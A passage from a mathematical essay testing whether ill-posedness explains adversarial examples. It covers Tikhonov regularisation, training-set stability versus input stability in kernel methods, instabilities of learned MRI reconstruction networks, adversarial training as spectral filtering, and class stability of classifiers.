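| Tikhonov solution | The learned function |

The operator returns the same function it receives and changes only the norm used to measure it. A fine ripple can have a tiny root-mean-square value and a very large norm in $H$, so a slight change in $m$ can require a very large change in $f$. Because the operator is compact, the earlier account of shrinking singular values applies to it whenever $H$ has infinitely many dimensions. *Learning a regression function via Tikhonov regularization* (Jalnapurkar, 2014) gives a more intuitive reason for the ill-posedness. Examples provide estimates of the total of the labels over each region of inputs, and recovering the function from these totals is, loosely speaking, differentiation.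 Premise 1 is therefore a theorem for this method.

The noise has two parts. One is the difference between the average of $y_i\,k(x_i,\cdot)$ over the training set and its average over the whole population. The other is the difference between the sampling operator and the exact one, each composed with its adjoint. De Vito and colleagues prove that both parts shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt n$. For labels of $\pm1$ and a Gaussian kernel, their formula shows that both are at most about 0.012 with 95% probability when $n = 60{,}000$. The bound gives the noise level that Bakushinskii's veto requires, because the number of examples is always known.

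If the two parts are at most $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the learned function differs from the one that the same $\lambda$ would give for the whole population by a root-mean-square distance of at most

$$\frac{\delta_1}{2\sqrt\lambda} + \frac{\delta_2}{4\lambda} .$$

The factor $1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$ is again the largest amplification of Tikhonov's filter. With 60,000 examples and $\lambda = 0.1$, the distance is at most 0.05. The consistency result follows. If $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-b}$ for some $b$ between 0 and 1/2, the expected squared error tends in probability to the lowest value that functions in $H$ can approach.

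This result does not cover perturbed test inputs. The training inputs are part of the operator and the labels are the data, but a new input $x$ is just a point where the finished solution is evaluated. In the hospital scanner, noise is an error in the X-ray readings, whereas moving $x$ corresponds to comparing two neighbouring points of the finished picture. A good reconstruction of a bone changes abruptly at the bone's edge, even if errors in the readings barely affect it.

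Consistency is also a weaker guarantee than the one Tikhonov's theory usually gives. De Vito and colleagues point out that it controls the residual, $\|Af - m\|$, not the error in the norm of $H$. The residual is an average over the input distribution. A score that is wrong by 2 on one input in a million adds only 0.000004 to the mean squared error, but an attacker searches for such inputs.

In a later paper, *Spectral Methods for Regularization in Learning Theory*, the same group (Rosasco, De Vito and Verri) extends the result from Tikhonov's filter to a family of filters that includes gradient descent with early stopping. They remark that stability in learning, unlike in inverse problems, refers to perturbations caused by the random sampling of the training set.

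### Removing one training example

*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defines sensitivity to the training set precisely, without using inverse problems. A method has uniform stability $\beta$ if, for every training set, removing any one example changes the loss at every possible labelled input by at most $\beta$. These inputs include adversarial ones, but the definition compares two functions at the same input, so it does not limit how much one function changes between two inputs.

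A penalty $\lambda\|f\|_H^2$ makes the learned function stable to the removal of one training example. The support vector machine, for instance, combines this penalty with the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$, which is zero once the score $f(x)$ has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Removing one example changes the average loss by an amount of order $1/n$, and the curvature of the penalty keeps the new minimiser close to the old one. For a Gaussian kernel, the two functions differ by at most $1/(2\lambda n)$ in the norm of $H$ and therefore, by the reproducing property, by at most that much at every input. With $n = 60{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, removing one training image changes the score at any input by less than 0.00009.

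The benefit is a guarantee about new data. With the same numbers, there is a 95% probability that the error rate on new inputs is at most about 0.105 above a slightly stricter version of the training error. With $\lambda = 0.01$ this margin exceeds 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The guarantee also requires new inputs to be drawn at random from the same source as the training set, so it doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

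Nearest-neighbour classification illustrates the difference between the two properties more realistically than the methods above. It labels an input by a vote among the $k$ closest training examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that removing one example changes the label of a random new input with probability at most $k/n$, which is below 0.0001 for $k = 5$ and $n = 60{,}000$. This bound is the same whether images of different classes are far apart or differ by a single pixel step.

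Training for stability to the input can reduce stability to the training set. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier finding that adversarial training by stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure, is not uniformly stable. This finding is consistent with a familiar problem in practice, that robust accuracy on test data starts to fall if training goes on too long. For convex losses, *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) derives a bound on the generalisation error that grows with the size of the perturbations used in training. The conflict can be avoided, because Xiao and colleagues also construct an adversarial training procedure that is uniformly stable. But the fact that it occurs at all suggests that the two kinds of stability are different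 properties.

### A bound that connects the two

Regularised least squares does have a real link between them, which takes three short steps to derive.

First, compare the minimiser $f_\lambda$ with the function that is zero everywhere. With labels of $\pm1$, the zero function has a squared error of 1 on every example and no penalty, so its total is 1. The minimiser can't do worse. Its penalty alone is therefore at most 1, which gives

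$$\lambda\|f_\lambda\|_H^2 \le 1, \qquad \|f_\lambda\|_H \le \frac{1}{\sqrt\lambda} .$$

Bousquet and Elisseeff use the same comparison for general losses. The hinge loss of the zero function is also 1, so the same bound holds for support vector machines.

Next, apply the reproducing property at two inputs and use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$|f(x)-f(x')| = |\langle f,\, k(x,\cdot)-k(x',\cdot)\rangle_H| \le \|f\|_H\,\|k(x,\cdot)-k(x',\cdot)\|_H .$$

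The norm of $f$ is a Lipschitz constant for $f$ when the distance between inputs is defined by the kernel. *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Fiedler, 2023) describes this result as folklore.

Last, convert that distance into the ordinary one. For a Gaussian kernel and an input change of length $r$,

$$\|k(x,\cdot)-k(x',\cdot)\|_H^2 = 2 - 2e^{-r^2/2s^2} \le \frac{r^2}{s^2},$$

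because $1-e^{-t}\le t$. Putting the steps together,

$$|f_\lambda(x)-f_\lambda(x')| \le \frac{r}{s\sqrt\lambda} .$$

The penalty that makes learning stable against changes in the training set also limits how fast the score can change with the input. This is the best argument for premise 3.

For MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by one 8-bit step gives $r = 28/255 \approx 0.11$. With a kernel of width $s = 5$, the bound takes the following values.

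| $\lambda$ | Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Largest score change, one step per pixel | Safe radius at a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 20 | 2.2 | 0.05 |

At $\lambda = 0.01$, a digit with a score of 0.8 is provably safe from a one-step change. Moving every pixel by 0.1 gives $r = 2.8$ and a bound of 5.6, which is too large to guarantee anything for scores around 1.

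As with any Lipschitz bound, a gentler slope helps only if the scores don't shrink in proportion, and here they can. Suppose the training set has one positive and one negative example. The solution is a positive bump on one and an equal negative bump on the other, so the decision boundary lies exactly halfway between them for every $\lambda$. If the two are many kernel widths apart, raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1 shrinks the height of both bumps from 0.98 to 0.33. The slope and all the scores fall by two thirds, and no margin changes. A squared penalty on the weights of a linear classifier can also shrink the scores without changing the margins. With more examples, $\lambda$ does move the boundary, but not necessarily away from the data.

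*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) computes a separate guarantee for each input instead of relying on one global constant. It also directly penalises sensitivity to the input in kernel methods and neural networks.

### What kernel experiments show

A large $\lambda$ and a wide, smooth kernel make the bound smaller. To see the effect of smoothness, we can repeat the last step of the derivation for the Laplacian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-x'\|/s)$, which has a sharp peak. The score can change by up to $\sqrt{2r/s}/\sqrt\lambda$, which is 14 times the Gaussian bound for an input change of one hundredth of the kernel width.

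Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, tested all three settings and found little support for the advice. The value of $\lambda$ mattered little until it was very large. Large values then improved robust accuracy on three of four image datasets, at some cost in ordinary accuracy, but gave no consistent benefit on the fourth. With the Laplacian kernel, narrower kernels were generally more robust than wider ones, while the Gaussian results varied by dataset. Smoother kernels were less robust on three datasets and showed no clear pattern on the other. The difference between the kernels is visible in the robust accuracy of their support vector machines on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes:

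| Budget ($\ell_\infty$) | Laplacian kernel | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 89.6% |
| 1/255 | 88.4% | 86.3% |
| 8/255 | 69.1% | 50.7% |
| 20/255 | 34.8% | 8.3% |

With the logistic loss, however, the Gaussian kernel was the more robust of the two. The experimenters chose each model for its accuracy on unperturbed inputs, so the kernels in the table may differ in width as well as in shape.

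These results don't contradict the bound, which is only an upper limit, but they show that we can learn little from it about actual classifiers. Part of the reason is that $\lambda$ was so small. Yadav and colleagues add the penalty to the sum of the squared errors rather than to their average. With 60,000 training images, the largest penalty weight they considered when tuning least squares, 1, therefore corresponds to $\lambda \approx 0.000017$ in the notation used here. The bound on the Lipschitz constant is then about $245/s$, far too weak to be a useful guarantee. Yet these nearly unregularised kernel machines were more robust than ordinarily trained neural networks on most of the image datasets, so Tikhonov's penalty can hardly explain their robustness.

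The bound is also loose because it covers changes in $k(x,\cdot)$ that no change to the input can produce. The norm of $f$ is the largest change in score per unit of movement of $k(x,\cdot)$ in any direction in $H$, and most of those directions don't correspond to altering an image. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) reports that training against an adversary who can perturb $k(x,\cdot)$ freely in $H$ often performs about as well as kernel least squares with a carefully tuned $\lambda$. Tikhonov's penalty is therefore closely connected to adversarial perturbations of $k(x,\cdot)$, which a real attacker can't make directly.

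### Why more data can weaken the bound

Consistency requires $\lambda$ to go to zero as the training set grows, which sends $1/(s\sqrt\lambda)$ to infinity. The rule $\lambda = n^{-1/4}$ satisfies the condition of De Vito and colleagues. Under the same rule, a support vector machine becomes more stable to changes in the training set as $n$ grows, but less stable to changes in the input.

| Training examples | $\lambda$ | Largest score change from removing one example | Bound on the Lipschitz constant |
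|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 0.1 | $5\times10^{-4}$ | $3.2/s$ |
| $10^8$ | 0.01 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $10/s$ |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.001 | $5\times10^{-10}$ | $32/s$ |

A growing bound doesn't prove that the function itself gets steeper. Whether its norm grows depends on the target. Write $m_j$ for the amount of the $j$-th data pattern in the regression function $m$, and $\sigma_j$ for the corresponding singular value. With the whole population as data, Tikhonov's filter gives

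$$\|f_\lambda\|_H^2 = \sum_j \left(\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j^2+\lambda}\right)^2 m_j^2 ,$$

which rises towards $\sum_j m_j^2/\sigma_j^2$ as $\lambda$ goes to zero. If $m$ belongs to $H$, that sum is its squared norm and the solutions stay bounded. Rosasco, Caponnetto and colleagues, in *Learning, Regularization and Ill-Posed Inverse Problems*, bound the extra error from sampling in the norm of $H$ for this case. Their bound goes to zero if $\lambda$ shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/3}$, which is a stricter condition than consistency needs.

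If $H$ can approximate $m$ but does not contain it, the sum is infinite and the norm must diverge. The norm of functions learned from samples must also diverge if the method is consistent, because functions whose norm stays below a fixed limit can't come arbitrarily close, in root-mean-square distance, to a target outside $H$.

Classification easily produces such targets. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, and the label is the sign of $x$. The regression function jumps from $-1$ to 1 at zero, while every function in the Gaussian space is continuous. A score whose slope never exceeds $L$ (with $L \ge 1$) has a mean squared error of at least $1/(3L)$, so reducing the error to 0.001 requires a slope of at least 333. But the score $f(x) = x$, with a slope of 1, gets every label right. The steep score has the same boundary, so the margin of every input is $|x|$ under both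 scores. The slope grows because the score has to match the values $\pm1$ right up to the boundary, and this growth does not harm the classifier.

The norm need not diverge if a gap separates the classes. Suppose that no inputs occur within some strip between them. The Gaussian space then contains a function $f^*$ whose score is at least 1 on every possible positive input and at most $-1$ on every possible negative one. Its hinge loss is zero. Comparing the support vector machine's solution with $f^*$ instead of the zero function gives

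$$\lambda\|f_\lambda\|_H^2 \le \lambda\|f^*\|_H^2 ,$$

so its norm never exceeds that of $f^*$, however small $\lambda$ or large $n$ becomes. The Lipschitz constant is then at most $\|f^*\|_H/s$. For a gap of width $w$, $f^*$ has to climb from $-1$ to 1 over that distance, so this limit is at least $2/w$ and a narrow gap gives a weak guarantee. The choice of loss matters too. Least squares aims for scores of exactly $\pm1$, which no function in the Gaussian space can equal throughout a region, so its norm diverges even with a gap. A less smooth kernel can avoid this.

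### What remains of premise 3

Premise 3 is false if it means that instability to the training set and instability to the input are the same thing. A method can be barely affected by the removal of any one training example and still return a function that fails under a tiny input change. Collecting more data can also reduce sensitivity to the training set while the bound on sensitivity to the input gets worse. A proof that learning is ill-posed therefore doesn't explain adversarial perturbations without a further argument.

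Part of that argument exists for kernel methods. If $\lambda$ stays well above zero, or if a support vector machine learns classes with a wide gap between them, the penalty that stabilises learning also limits the slope of the score. Deep networks lack even this partial argument, because ordinary training does not penalise the norm of a fixed space $H$. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* attributes adversarial examples to the numerical instability of the trained solution, but that explanation would need a corresponding bound for networks. The two instabilities do coincide when a network's input is itself the noisy data of an inverse problem, as when a network reconstructs a scanner image from X-ray readings.

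## Learned image reconstruction, where ill-posedness does cause input instability

When a network reconstructs an image from scanner readings, premise 3 of the ill-posedness explanation holds by definition, because an error in the readings is a change to the network's input. Engineers train the network $\Psi$ on pairs $(Ax_i, x_i)$ of readings and known images, so after training it approximates an inverse of the forward operator $A$.

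Most of the experiments concern magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). An MRI scanner measures an image's Fourier coefficients, which give the strength of each of the striped patterns, from broad to fine, that make up the image. Measuring all of them is slow, so scanners usually measure a fraction and the reconstruction method estimates the rest.

### The first instability tests

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six published networks, four for MRI and two for X-ray tomography. In their main test, they searched for a change $r$ to the image, too small to notice, that made $\|\Psi(Ax+Ar)-\Psi(Ax)\|$ large. With Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, an invisible change produced false features that a doctor could take for anatomy, and larger but still barely visible changes made the reconstruction almost unrecognisable. With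 AUTOMAP, a network for brain scans, a heart symbol they had drawn on the image faded from the reconstruction as the change grew.

They also added small but clearly visible details, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checked whether these survived reconstruction. Ell 50, an X-ray network trained only on pictures of ellipses, erased them all. Deep MRI reproduced them well, although its training images contained nothing similar. Networks that did well on one of these two tests tended to do badly on the other. Finally, the researchers supplied more measurements than the networks had received in training. Of the five networks that accept extra measurements, three gave worse pictures, one did not improve, and Deep MRI improved.

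As a control, Antun and colleagues tested sparse regularisation, a classical method that looks for an image with few non-zero coefficients in a fixed transform, on the same perturbed readings. It still reconstructed the images well, so they concluded that the networks were at fault, not the ill-conditioning of the problem. But they had designed the perturbations only against the networks.

One of their results counts against a simple version of the ill-posedness explanation. Inverting the X-ray measurements is less stable than inverting a Fourier transform, yet the X-ray network Med 50 was less sensitive to tiny perturbations than three of the MRI networks. This is partly because, in MRI, every measured coefficient has a singular value of 1 and every skipped one has a singular value of 0, so setting the skipped coefficients to zero gives a blurred or streaky picture but never amplifies noise.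 Undersampled MRI fails Hadamard's uniqueness condition, and instability appears only when a method is used to recover the skipped coefficients.

### Two images with nearly the same readings

In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) prove that accurately recovering detail missing from the measurements can force a reconstruction method to be unstable. The "kernel" here is the set of objects that $A$ maps to zero, and is unrelated to the kernels of regularised least squares.

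Suppose a method $\Psi$ reconstructs two images $x$ and $x'$ from their exact readings, each with an error of at most $a$. Let $D$ be the distance between the images and $b$ the distance between their readings. By the triangle inequality,

$$D \le \|x-\Psi(Ax)\| + \|\Psi(Ax)-\Psi(Ax')\| + \|\Psi(Ax')-x'\| \le 2a + \|\Psi(Ax)-\Psi(Ax')\| .$$

Changing the readings by $b$ therefore changes the output by at least $D-2a$, which gives

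$$\frac{\|\Psi(Ax)-\Psi(Ax')\|}{\|Ax-Ax'\|} \;\ge\; \frac{D-2a}{b} .$$

If the two images differ a lot but their readings hardly differ, a method that reconstructs both accurately must have a large Lipschitz constant near $Ax$. Gottschling and colleagues bound both $a$ and $b$ by a single number $\eta$. They show that the local Lipschitz constant, over readings within a distance $\varepsilon \ge \eta$, is at least $(D-2\eta)/\varepsilon$.

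Their example is an MRI image with and without a small tumour, two versions a distance $D = 0.4$ apart. The scanner measures mainly coarse detail and the tumour consists mainly of fine detail, so the readings differ by only $b = 0.00557$. A method that reconstructs both images to within 0.00557 must have a Lipschitz constant of at least $(0.4 - 0.0111)/0.00557 \approx 70$. Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to recover both images, then found one small change to the readings that made a tumour appear in the healthy image and another that removed the tumour from the diseased one.

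The same inequality limits how accurate a stable method can be. A method with Lipschitz constant $L$ must have an error of at least $(D - Lb)/2$ on one of the two images. For $L = 1$ this bound is 0.197, almost half the size of the tumour, and for $L = 50$ it is still 0.06. Sparse regularisation was stable in this example, but it did not show the tumour.

If the difference between two images lies entirely in the kernel, their readings are identical and no method can recover both. Instability comes from pairs whose difference is close to the kernel, so that their readings are nearly identical. The kernel is large enough to allow many such pairs. When a scanner measures a quarter of the 65,536 coefficients of a 256 by 256 pixel image, the kernel has 49,152 dimensions. Ordinary training rewards a network for recovering every training image, including both images in such a pair.

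Requiring the output to reproduce the readings does not help, because a network that recovered both images perfectly would meet this requirement and be just as steep. Random noise will sometimes do the same damage as an attacker, because $\Psi$ is continuous and any perturbation close enough to a harmful one is therefore harmful too. The theorem does not give the probability of this, which could be tiny. In one test of Deep MRI, though, the worst of 100 random noise patterns added a false dark area to the picture.

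The proof never uses the fact that $\Psi$ is a network. Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues (2022), in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, prove a similar result for problems with at least as many readings as unknowns, where nothing is lost but some singular values are small. If a method has an error of at most $a$ on exact data, and every object is possible, then noise of size $\varepsilon$ along the weakest data pattern produces an error of at least

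$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma_{\min}} - a .$$

For the earlier two-number operator $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$, a method accurate to within 0.1 on exact data can be wrong by 0.9 when the noise has size 0.1. This depends on every object being possible. Real images are a small subset of all pixel arrays, and if no two plausible images differ mainly by a weak pattern, a method can be both accurate and stable on plausible images. Experiments are needed to show how often real scans contain pairs that do differ in this way.

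### Networks against total variation

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, corrected the one-sided comparison by attacking the classical method as well. Their benchmark was total variation (TV) minimisation. Among the images that fit the readings to within the noise level, it picks the one with the smallest total of brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. It suits images made of flat regions with sharp edges, and has proven error bounds for them. They tuned the method to the noise, an advantage the networks did not have.

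They trained more than 25 networks. For each test image, they searched for the change of a given size to the readings that maximised the reconstruction error. The table gives average errors on knee scans from the public fastMRI collection, as a percentage of the size of the image. UNet cleans up a rough first reconstruction. ItNet alternates similar clean-up with steps that make the image fit the readings more closely.

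| Adversarial noise | TV | UNet | ItNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.4% | 8.2% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 10.3% | 8.7% | 7.7% |
| 2.5% | 13.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% |

The networks were more accurate to begin with and lost less accuracy under attack. On simulated pictures of ellipses, the results were closer. Adversarial noise of 8% caused errors of 20.7% for TV and 19.0% for ItNet, while random noise of the same size caused errors of only 5.5% and 2.5%. A large gap between the errors caused by worst-case and random noise is therefore not unique to networks.

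Genzel and colleagues attribute much of this robustness to adding fresh random noise to the readings throughout training. In a test on handwritten digits, a version of ItNet trained without noise broke down at about 15% adversarial noise. The tumour example suggests why training with noise helps. If the training noise is much larger than the 0.00557 that separates the two sets of readings, the same noisy readings could come from either image. The network then does best, on average, by returning an image between the two, which removes the steep jump but also blurs the tumour.

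Robustness also depended on which coefficients were measured. In their main MRI test, Genzel and colleagues measured about 17% of them, along lines radiating from the centre. The standard fastMRI pattern measures about 23%, along parallel lines. Both TV and a network were less robust with the standard pattern, despite the extra data, because some visible image features lie closer to the kernel of its measurement operator. The operator is the likely cause because changing it weakened two very different methods in the same way.

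More recent experiments have not settled the dispute. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) attacked two pretrained networks on fastMRI data, trying to make them add a short white line to the middle of the image. For brain scans, changing the input by about 1% changed the output by an average of 76% for a UNet, with wide variation between scans, and 10% for VarNet. They note that this contradicts Genzel and colleagues and that researchers have not reached a consensus. Training may partly explain the difference, since Genzel and colleagues trained their own networks on noisy measurements. Buğday and colleagues also do not report testing the attack on a classical method. *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (2024) describes similar worst-case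 errors for diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in stages.

Tikhonov's own method is no safer when its parameter is small. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (Auras, Gandikota and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on one-dimensional signals with half as many readings as unknowns, attacking each method with a perturbation of the same size. Its version of Tikhonov regularisation penalises differences between neighbouring values.

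| Method | Squared error before attack | Squared error after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tikhonov, $\alpha = 10^{-7}$ | 4.4 | 86.4 |
| Tikhonov, $\alpha = 100$ | 30.9 | 51.5 |
| TV | 0.7 | 11.5 |
| U-Net | 0.4 | 25.5 |
| ItNet | 0.3 | 23.6 |

The smaller $\alpha$ gave the better Tikhonov reconstruction before the attack but the worst result in the table after it. The larger $\alpha$ oversmoothed the signal even before the attack. TV was more robust to the attack than the networks on these signals, unlike on the knee scans, probably because the signals were piecewise constant and matched its assumptions exactly.

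### Which directions an attack uses

If ill-posedness causes these failures, attacks should exploit the patterns that $A$ nearly erases. Evangelista and colleagues' bound supports this in theory, since noise along the weakest pattern is enough to make any accurate method fail.

The experimental evidence is less direct. Auras and colleagues review tests in which attacks badly damaged the reconstructed picture, yet applying $A$ to the damaged picture still gave nearly the right readings. Two pictures that look very different but produce similar readings must differ mainly in patterns with small singular values. Auras and colleagues take this as a hint that attacks work through those patterns but leave a direct check to future research, so the claim remains a well-supported guess.

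The same reasoning shows why a fixed limit on the Lipschitz constant cannot fully solve the problem. Auras and colleagues point out that, for an ill-posed problem in which exact data determine the object, the Lipschitz constant must grow without bound as the noise shrinks and the method approaches the true inverse. A small fixed constant would rule out accurate reconstruction even from nearly perfect data. They also cite a case in which limiting the Lipschitz constant of image-denoising networks to at most 1 drastically reduced their performance.

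### Adversarial training as a regularisation method

For a simple class of reconstructions, Burger and colleagues work out exactly what training does to each pattern. A spectral reconstruction takes the singular patterns of $A$ as given and learns one number $g_n$ for each:

$$Ry = \sum_n g_n \langle y, u_n\rangle\, v_n .$$

The choice $g_n = 1/\sigma_n$ gives the pseudo-inverse, and Tikhonov's filter is another possible choice.

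Consider training with random noise first. If the noise has a mean square of $\delta^2$ in each data pattern, and the amount of $v_n$ in the objects has a mean square of $\Pi_n$, the lowest average squared error comes from

$$g_n = \frac{\sigma_n}{\sigma_n^2 + \delta^2/\Pi_n} .$$

This is Tikhonov's filter with a separate regularisation parameter, $\delta^2/\Pi_n$, for each pattern. The precaution Genzel and colleagues recommend is therefore a form of Tikhonov regularisation, at least for spectral reconstructions. Training sets the parameters automatically, because the noisy examples reflect the noise level.

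Adversarial training replaces the random noise with the worst noise of size at most $\delta$ for each object. There is no simple formula for the best $g_n$ in that case, but Burger and colleagues can still prove convergence by comparing it with a filter that is easy to analyse:

1. Take $g_n = 1/\sigma_n$, but never let it exceed $1/\sqrt\delta$.
2. Noise of size $\delta$ then causes an error of at most $\delta/\sqrt\delta = \sqrt\delta$, which goes to zero with $\delta$.
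3. The filter has a bias only on patterns with $\sigma_n < \sqrt\delta$. As $\delta$ shrinks, these patterns make up a vanishing part of the objects, so the bias goes to zero too.
4. Adversarial training chooses the $g_n$ with the lowest average worst-case error, so it does at least as well as this filter.

For example, with $\delta = 0.01$, the comparison filter amplifies noise at most tenfold, so noise adds at most 0.1 to the error. Bakushinskii's veto does not apply, because the trainer sets the attack budget equal to the noise level $\delta$.

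An exact formula does exist for an adversary who can change every data pattern by up to $\delta$ at once. This is an $\ell_\infty$ budget, applied to the singular patterns instead of to pixels. Each pattern then becomes a separate problem. Suppose the object contains an amount $c$ of the pattern, and the filter value $g$ lies between 0 and $1/\sigma$. The filter loses $(1-\sigma g)|c|$ of the pattern, and the adversary adds an error of $g\delta$ in the same direction, so the worst error is

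$$(1-\sigma g)|c| + g\delta = |c| + g\,(\delta - \sigma|c|) .$$

This is a straight line in $g$, so the best value is at one end of the range. If $\sigma|c| > \delta$, the line slopes down and the best choice is full inversion, $g = 1/\sigma$. If $\sigma|c| < \delta$, the line slopes up and the best choice is to drop the pattern, $g = 0$.

With $\delta = 0.05$ and a finite list of patterns, each with a coefficient of size 1, the adversarially trained filter keeps only the patterns with $\sigma$ above 0.05. The filter trained on random noise of size $\delta$ is the Tikhonov filter with $\alpha = \delta^2 = 0.0025$.

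| $\sigma$ | Adversarial filter | Tikhonov filter | Worst error, adversarial filter | Worst error, Tikhonov filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8.0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.06 | 16.7 | 9.8 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 9.8 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 3.8 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Tikhonov's filter changes smoothly and treats patterns just above and just below the cutoff almost alike. This suits random noise, which is as likely to cancel the filter's bias as to add to it. An adversary always chooses noise that adds to the bias, so partial damping gains nothing. The adversarial filter amplifies noise in the pattern with $\sigma = 0.06$ more than Tikhonov's does, but still has the smaller worst-case error.

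The cutoff is less sharp when the coefficients vary from object to object. If their size is 1 or 3 with equal probability, the optimal filter fully inverts patterns with $\sigma \ge 0.025$, drops those with $\sigma \le 0.02$ and partly damps those in between. Burger and colleagues prove that training against this adversary also gives a convergent method. Their result holds even for objects from a different distribution than the training set, provided the mean square size of those objects is finite.

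An earlier paper, *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (2020), showed that adversarial training turns a simple linear network into a filter on singular values. It also reports better results than other methods for deep, nonlinear networks on digits and faces, although the networks' behaviour depended on the conditioning of $A$. Auras and colleagues note that adversarial training can make deep networks more robust to roughly known attacks, but it doesn't guarantee robustness and it lowers image quality.

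Premise 4 is therefore a theorem for spectral reconstruction, provided we accept losing the weak patterns. The tumour in the earlier example had readings of size 0.00557, so no method can reliably show it if the noise is ten times larger.

### The missing forward operator

Genzel and colleagues also tested a classifier on reconstructed images. They took 300 random measurements of each MNIST digit, reconstructed its 784 pixels with either TV or a network, and passed the result to the classifier. Then they perturbed the measurements to make the classifier err. With every reconstruction method, accuracy was almost perfect for small perturbations and fell to zero as they grew. In the examples they show, a person could still recognise the reconstructed digit as a 9 when the classifier no longer did. The classifier failed even though the reconstruction was stable, so regularising the inverse problem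 had not made the classifier robust.

Applying the theory to the classifier itself would require a forward operator $A$ that maps the unknown to the data. In object recognition, the unknown is the label and the data is the photograph, so $A$ would have to map the label "cat" to the photograph the camera took. The label doesn't determine that photograph, because many different photographs show cats.

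We could enlarge the unknown to include the whole scene: the animal's shape and pose, the lighting and the camera's position. $A$ would then be the process by which a camera forms an image. But training sets for classifiers don't contain such descriptions, and the classifier doesn't have to recover them. Even if a tiny change to the photograph greatly altered the best estimate of the lighting, the animal would still be a cat, so instability in recovering the scene would not explain instability in the label. The operator that De Vito and colleagues define for regularised least squares doesn't explain it either, because its data are the training labels, not the photograph.

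Without $A$ there are no singular values, so the theory can't be used to predict which perturbations are dangerous or which patterns a filter should drop. Borrowing the operator of a typical camera or scanner doesn't seem to help. Auras and colleagues observe that image classifiers are also vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations, which are broad, smooth patterns that many imaging operators preserve well. Antun and colleagues call the two kinds of instability "totally unrelated". MRI has accurate methods whose output depends continuously on the readings, whereas the answer to "is there a cat in the image?" has to change abruptly from yes to no at some point.

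## Which of Hadamard's three conditions classification violates

That abrupt change from yes to no violates Hadamard's stability condition, so in one sense every useful classifier solves an ill-posed problem. But "the problem" can mean either finding a classifier from training examples or using the finished classifier to label an input, which is the step an attacker interferes with. Hadamard's conditions give different results for the two.

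| Condition | Finding the classifier | Labelling an input |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Can fail, depending on the loss | Holds, because some category always has the highest score |
| Uniqueness | Fails, because many functions fit the same examples | Holds, given a rule for ties |
| Stability | Fails for least squares without a penalty | Fails, but only at the decision boundary |

### Why every classifier jumps

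Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, start from an elementary fact. If the possible inputs form a connected set (one that is all in one piece), a classifier that gives more than one label has no finite Lipschitz constant. Along a path between two inputs with different labels, the label must jump somewhere, because labels come from a finite list and can't change gradually. Inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together while their labels differ by a fixed amount, so the ratio of output change to input change has no upper limit.

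This argument applies to a flawless classifier as much as to a fragile one, and even to a person sorting photographs into cats and lorries, so it does not explain fragility. Fragility depends on where the jump lies. If every photograph the classifier will receive is far from the decision boundary, no small change can flip a label, even though the Lipschitz constant is infinite.

Removing a strip around the boundary makes the Lipschitz constant finite but hardly more informative. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from −1 to 1, except those within 0.1 of zero, and the label is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The Lipschitz constant is $1/0.2 = 5$. If we rename the label 1 as "1000", the constant becomes 5,000, although every input stays in the same category. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number also changes their Lipschitz constant without changing any label.

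### Class stability

Liu and Hansen therefore measure stability by distances between inputs, without using the numerical values of labels or scores. If $h_f(x)$ is the margin of $x$ and $M$ is the set of inputs, their class stability is

$$S(f) = \int_M h_f(x)\,dx .$$

Liu and Hansen illustrate it with three classifiers on the interval from −1 to 1, all with infinite Lipschitz constants. The first returns the sign of $x$, so the margin is |x| and the class stability is 1. The second is the same except that it reverses the labels at ±0.5, which lowers the class stability to 0.375 by direct calculation (they give 0.5). The third returns the sign for rational numbers and the opposite sign for irrational ones. Every input is then arbitrarily close to inputs with the other label, so the class stability is 0.

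The integral weights every possible input equally. This is a drawback for images, because almost all arrays of pixel values look like static, and a classifier could have wide margins on static but narrow ones on photographs. The average margin over the data distribution, which Fawzi and colleagues used, is therefore more relevant to attacks. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) also uses that average and links it to the number of parameters a network needs.

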